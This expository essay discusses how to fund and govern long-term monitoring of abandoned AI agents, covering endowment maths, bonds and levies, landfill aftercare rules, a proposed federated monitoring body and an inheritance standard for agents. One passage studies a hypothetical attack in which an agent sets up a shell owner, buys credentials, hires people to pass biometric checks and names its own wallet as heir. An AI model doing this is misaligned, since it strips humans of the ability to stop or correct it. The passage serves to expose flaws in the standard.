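The steward should write down the condition for ending the watch before it begins, because a run of checks that find no activity is a poor reason to stop. If 30 monthly checks in a row find none, the chance of activity in any given month could still be as high as 10%, by the rule of three. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 clear monthly checks, or 25 years. A letter from the hosting company confirming the system's deletion could settle the question in a day.

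Stewards also leave, so the register has to remain usable after a handover. The old and new stewards should both run the checks for at least one full review period and compare the results, because a difference may reveal a step that nobody wrote down. The new steward also needs software that can open the old files and enough money to store them. The Conficker logs, for example, changed from plain text to a specialised format in late 2010, and by January 2013 they were growing by about half a gigabyte an hour.

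### Paying for thirty years or for ever

Suppose the watch costs $50,000 a year in today's money, and its fund earns 2% a year after inflation. If *C* is the yearly cost, *r* the real return and *n* the number of years, with payments at the end of each year, the fund needs:

*C* × (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ) / *r*

For 30 years, this comes to about $1.12 million. A fund that must last forever can spend only its return, so it needs *C*/*r*, or $2.5 million. The permanent watch costs only a little more than twice as much as the 30-year one because money set aside for the distant future has a long time to grow.

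How long the money lasts depends heavily on the return. If the fund earns 1% instead of the expected 2%, the $1.12 million runs out after about 25 years and the $2.5 million after about 70. Underestimating the cost has a similar effect. If the work costs $60,000 a year, the smaller fund lasts less than 24 years even at 2%.

A budget of $50,000 might pay for part of one person's time and some servers. If the three employees recommended for a group like Conficker's cost $150,000 each, the total would be $450,000 a year, and a permanent fund to cover it would need $22.5 million. It makes sense for one steward to watch many systems, since a team of that size would cost $900 a year per system if 500 were on the register.

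### Bond, levy, insurance or grant

A regulator or platform could raise this money in several ways.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bond | The operator deposits money before launch and recovers it after a proper shutdown | Ties up the same money for careful and careless operators |
| Levy | Every active operator pays a yearly fee into a common fund | Income falls when operators disappear |
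| Insurance | An insurer pays the steward if the operator disappears | The policy may lapse when the operator stops paying |
| Grant | A foundation or government pays for a fixed period | The funder may lose interest |

Suppose one operator in 20 disappears and leaves behind an agent that costs $10,000 to watch until somebody shuts it down. Requiring a $10,000 bond from each of 20 operators would tie up $200,000 to meet an expected bill of $10,000. Insurance would cost each operator $500 on average, plus the insurer's expenses. But a company in trouble may stop paying premiums months before it closes, so the policy could lapse before the steward needs it. Having each operator pay a single premium at launch avoids this.

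A levy has the opposite timing problem. Charging $50 a year for each of 1,000 active agents would cover a watch that costs $50,000 a year. If agents become less popular and only 400 remain active, the income falls to $20,000, while the number of abandoned agents has probably grown. The fund therefore has to build a reserve in good years, which governments and companies will be tempted to spend.

Bonds suit systems that could do serious damage, since an operator who wants the deposit back has a reason to shut the system down properly. A levy is better for the many small agents, where collecting and returning deposits would cost more than watching them. Neither raises money from an operator who avoids registration, so the common fund would have to cover those systems too. Grants are useful for starting the work before the other money arrives.

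### Landfill care as a precedent

Landfill owners face a similar problem, because a closed site earns nothing but can leak into groundwater for decades. US federal rules require the owner of a municipal landfill to maintain the cover, drain contaminated liquid and monitor groundwater and gas for 30 years after closure. The state may shorten or extend that period. While the site is still open, the owner has to estimate what an outside contractor would charge for the work, adjust the figure for inflation every year, and show where the money will come from. In the EU, a 1999 directive requires the price of dumping waste to cover closure and at least 30 years of care, so customers pay for that care before the site closes.

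The arrangement has flaws that an AI fund could easily repeat. Money planned for 30 years may run out while the site still needs care, because waste doesn't become safe on a fixed schedule. In 2001, the inspector general of the US Environmental Protection Agency found too little assurance that funds would be available for the full period of care. US rules also let a financially strong company promise to pay instead of setting money aside. If that company collapses quickly, the state is left with a promise and no money set aside. An insurer may cancel a landfill policy on 120 days' notice if the owner stops paying.

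A landfill also needs a permit, so a regulator can demand the money before the site opens, but most people who start an agent or publish a model don't need anyone's permission. The landfill approach could work where somebody already controls entry, as with a medical device that needs approval or a platform that lets agents hold money. It would have covered the bicycle agent only if the hosting company had asked for a deposit.

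### A federated monitoring body

Bollinger and colleagues propose an international body to monitor highly capable AI agents. Governments, AI safety institutes, universities, civil society groups and individual analysts would all contribute observations. The body would watch for systems departing from authorised behaviour and warn others in time to intervene. It would not regulate companies or respond to incidents itself. They partly model it on how the International Atomic Energy Agency uses public information alongside its inspections.

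The federated design suits long watches because the work can continue if one member closes. Its main weakness, which Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge, is that it could not compel anyone to hand over data. They also think cloud companies and inference providers are unlikely to share their records voluntarily. The body would have to keep proving its value to funders, but a steward who checks a dormant, abandoned agent for ten years and finds nothing has little to show them. Volunteers will prefer dramatic cases, so the paid staff would have to take the dull ones.

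The proposal asks for about $50 million over the first two to three years, mainly from foundations. The monitoring body would take no money from the AI companies it observes, on the grounds that it cannot judge a company freely if that company pays its salaries. Gifts passed through an intermediary foundation would create the same dependence. The companies could still lend computing power or give access to models, under written agreements that keep them from influencing what the body investigates or publishes.

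The case against voluntary industry money is sound, but foundations have problems too. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that foundations don't answer to the public, that their priorities change, and that those funding AI safety are concentrated in the United States and Britain. The proposal would therefore limit the share of money from any one funder or region. It doesn't discuss a compulsory levy. If a public authority collected the money, AI companies could not stop paying after a critical report. The body could then use industry money and stay independent of the companies, although a hostile government could still cut its budget.

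The $50 million grant would establish the body, but it would not fund a watch that lasts for decades. Spread over two to three years, it provides $17 million to $25 million a year. Sustaining that spending indefinitely would require a fund of $830 million to $1.25 billion, assuming a 2% real return.

The Shadowserver Foundation is perhaps the closest working example. Its *News & Insights* reviewed the foundation's 21st year in September 2026 and was still announcing new data in November. Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of the group's papers, refers readers to Shadowserver for current infection counts. Shadowserver also watches newer threats, and has sinkholed nearly 3 million devices infected with the BadBox malware since March 2025, according to NCSC Ireland, the country's cybersecurity centre. An organisation that follows many threats can keep its staff and servers busy when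 one threat goes quiet, which a group devoted to Conficker could not. Even so, Shadowserver had to search urgently for new funding in 2020, when its main sponsor, the network equipment company Cisco, withdrew.

### An agent that names itself heir

Another approach is to prevent agents from losing their owners. ERC-42424, a fictional standard in Hu and Fangting's work, requires every agent on the Ethereum blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. When a registry reports that the owner has died, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If nobody does, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent passes into common ownership. The idea builds on ERC-7878, a real Ethereum proposal from 2025 that lets people record a will for their digital tokens.

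Hu and Fangting then look for ways to defeat their own rules. A thief could bribe witnesses to report a living owner dead and take the agents. Someone who holds a dead owner's keys could hide the death and keep collecting the income. Most seriously, a program that hands over valuable property when a particular person dies gives somebody a motive for murder. Requiring several independent witnesses and a waiting period would help against false reports, because the owner could object, but it would do nothing to prevent murder.

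In the last attack, the agent follows every rule. It sets up a shell organisation as its owner, buys identity credentials, hires people to pass the biometric checks, and names a new wallet that it controls as the heir. When its real owner dies, ownership passes to that wallet, and the register shows a verified human owner who doesn't exist.

Hu and Fangting invented the scenario in conversation with language models, so it is not evidence of how likely such an attack is. But it does expose a real flaw in the standard, which requires checks that an owner's papers are in order but not that anyone is doing the owner's job. A better rule would require the heir to accept the role in person while the owner is alive, and to show once a year that they can stop the agent. An agent could still hire someone to do this, but that person would have signed for legal responsibility, which should raise the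 price, and would have a working way to stop the agent.

Any inheritance scheme has two other gaps. Hu and Fangting leave open whether an heir may refuse, and few people would want an agent that brings liability and no income. If the heir refuses, common ownership provides a nominal owner but no staff or budget. They also concede that nothing on an open blockchain forces an agent to adopt the standard. Hosting companies and payment issuers could pressure agents to adopt it by refusing to serve those without a living, tested heir.

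### Checking that the monitor still exists

A steward, like an operator, can disappear without anyone noticing. The public dashboard of Palisade's honeypot already shows how hard it is for an outsider to tell a quiet watch from one that has ended. The steward should therefore produce a heartbeat too, such as a dated report every three months with the number of systems checked and the result of a test. Somebody else has to run that test, because a steward who tests only its own equipment can publish good results for years without anyone reading the alerts. The tester could, for example, send the steward a staged report of a revived agent and time the response.

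The money can be used to enforce this. A trustee, such as a bank or public body, could hold the fund and release each quarter's payment only after the report arrives and the staged case has been answered. After two missed reports, the trustee would hand the register and the remaining money to a reserve steward, chosen and paid a small retainer in advance. The trustee could also fail, but it already has auditors and supervisors, and in many countries a court can replace a trustee that stops doing its job.

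Some of the steward's equipment becomes dangerous if nobody looks after it. While Conficker remained on millions of computers, its author could have regained control of them if the registries had stopped blocking its domain names. A criminal could have bought the abandoned PlugX address before Sekoia did. Someone could take over a steward's sinkhole in the same way if the sinkhole's domain name lapsed. Registrars sell most domain names for at most ten years at a time, so a 30-year watch needs at least two renewals, and the trustee should keep track of the renewal dates as well as holding the money.
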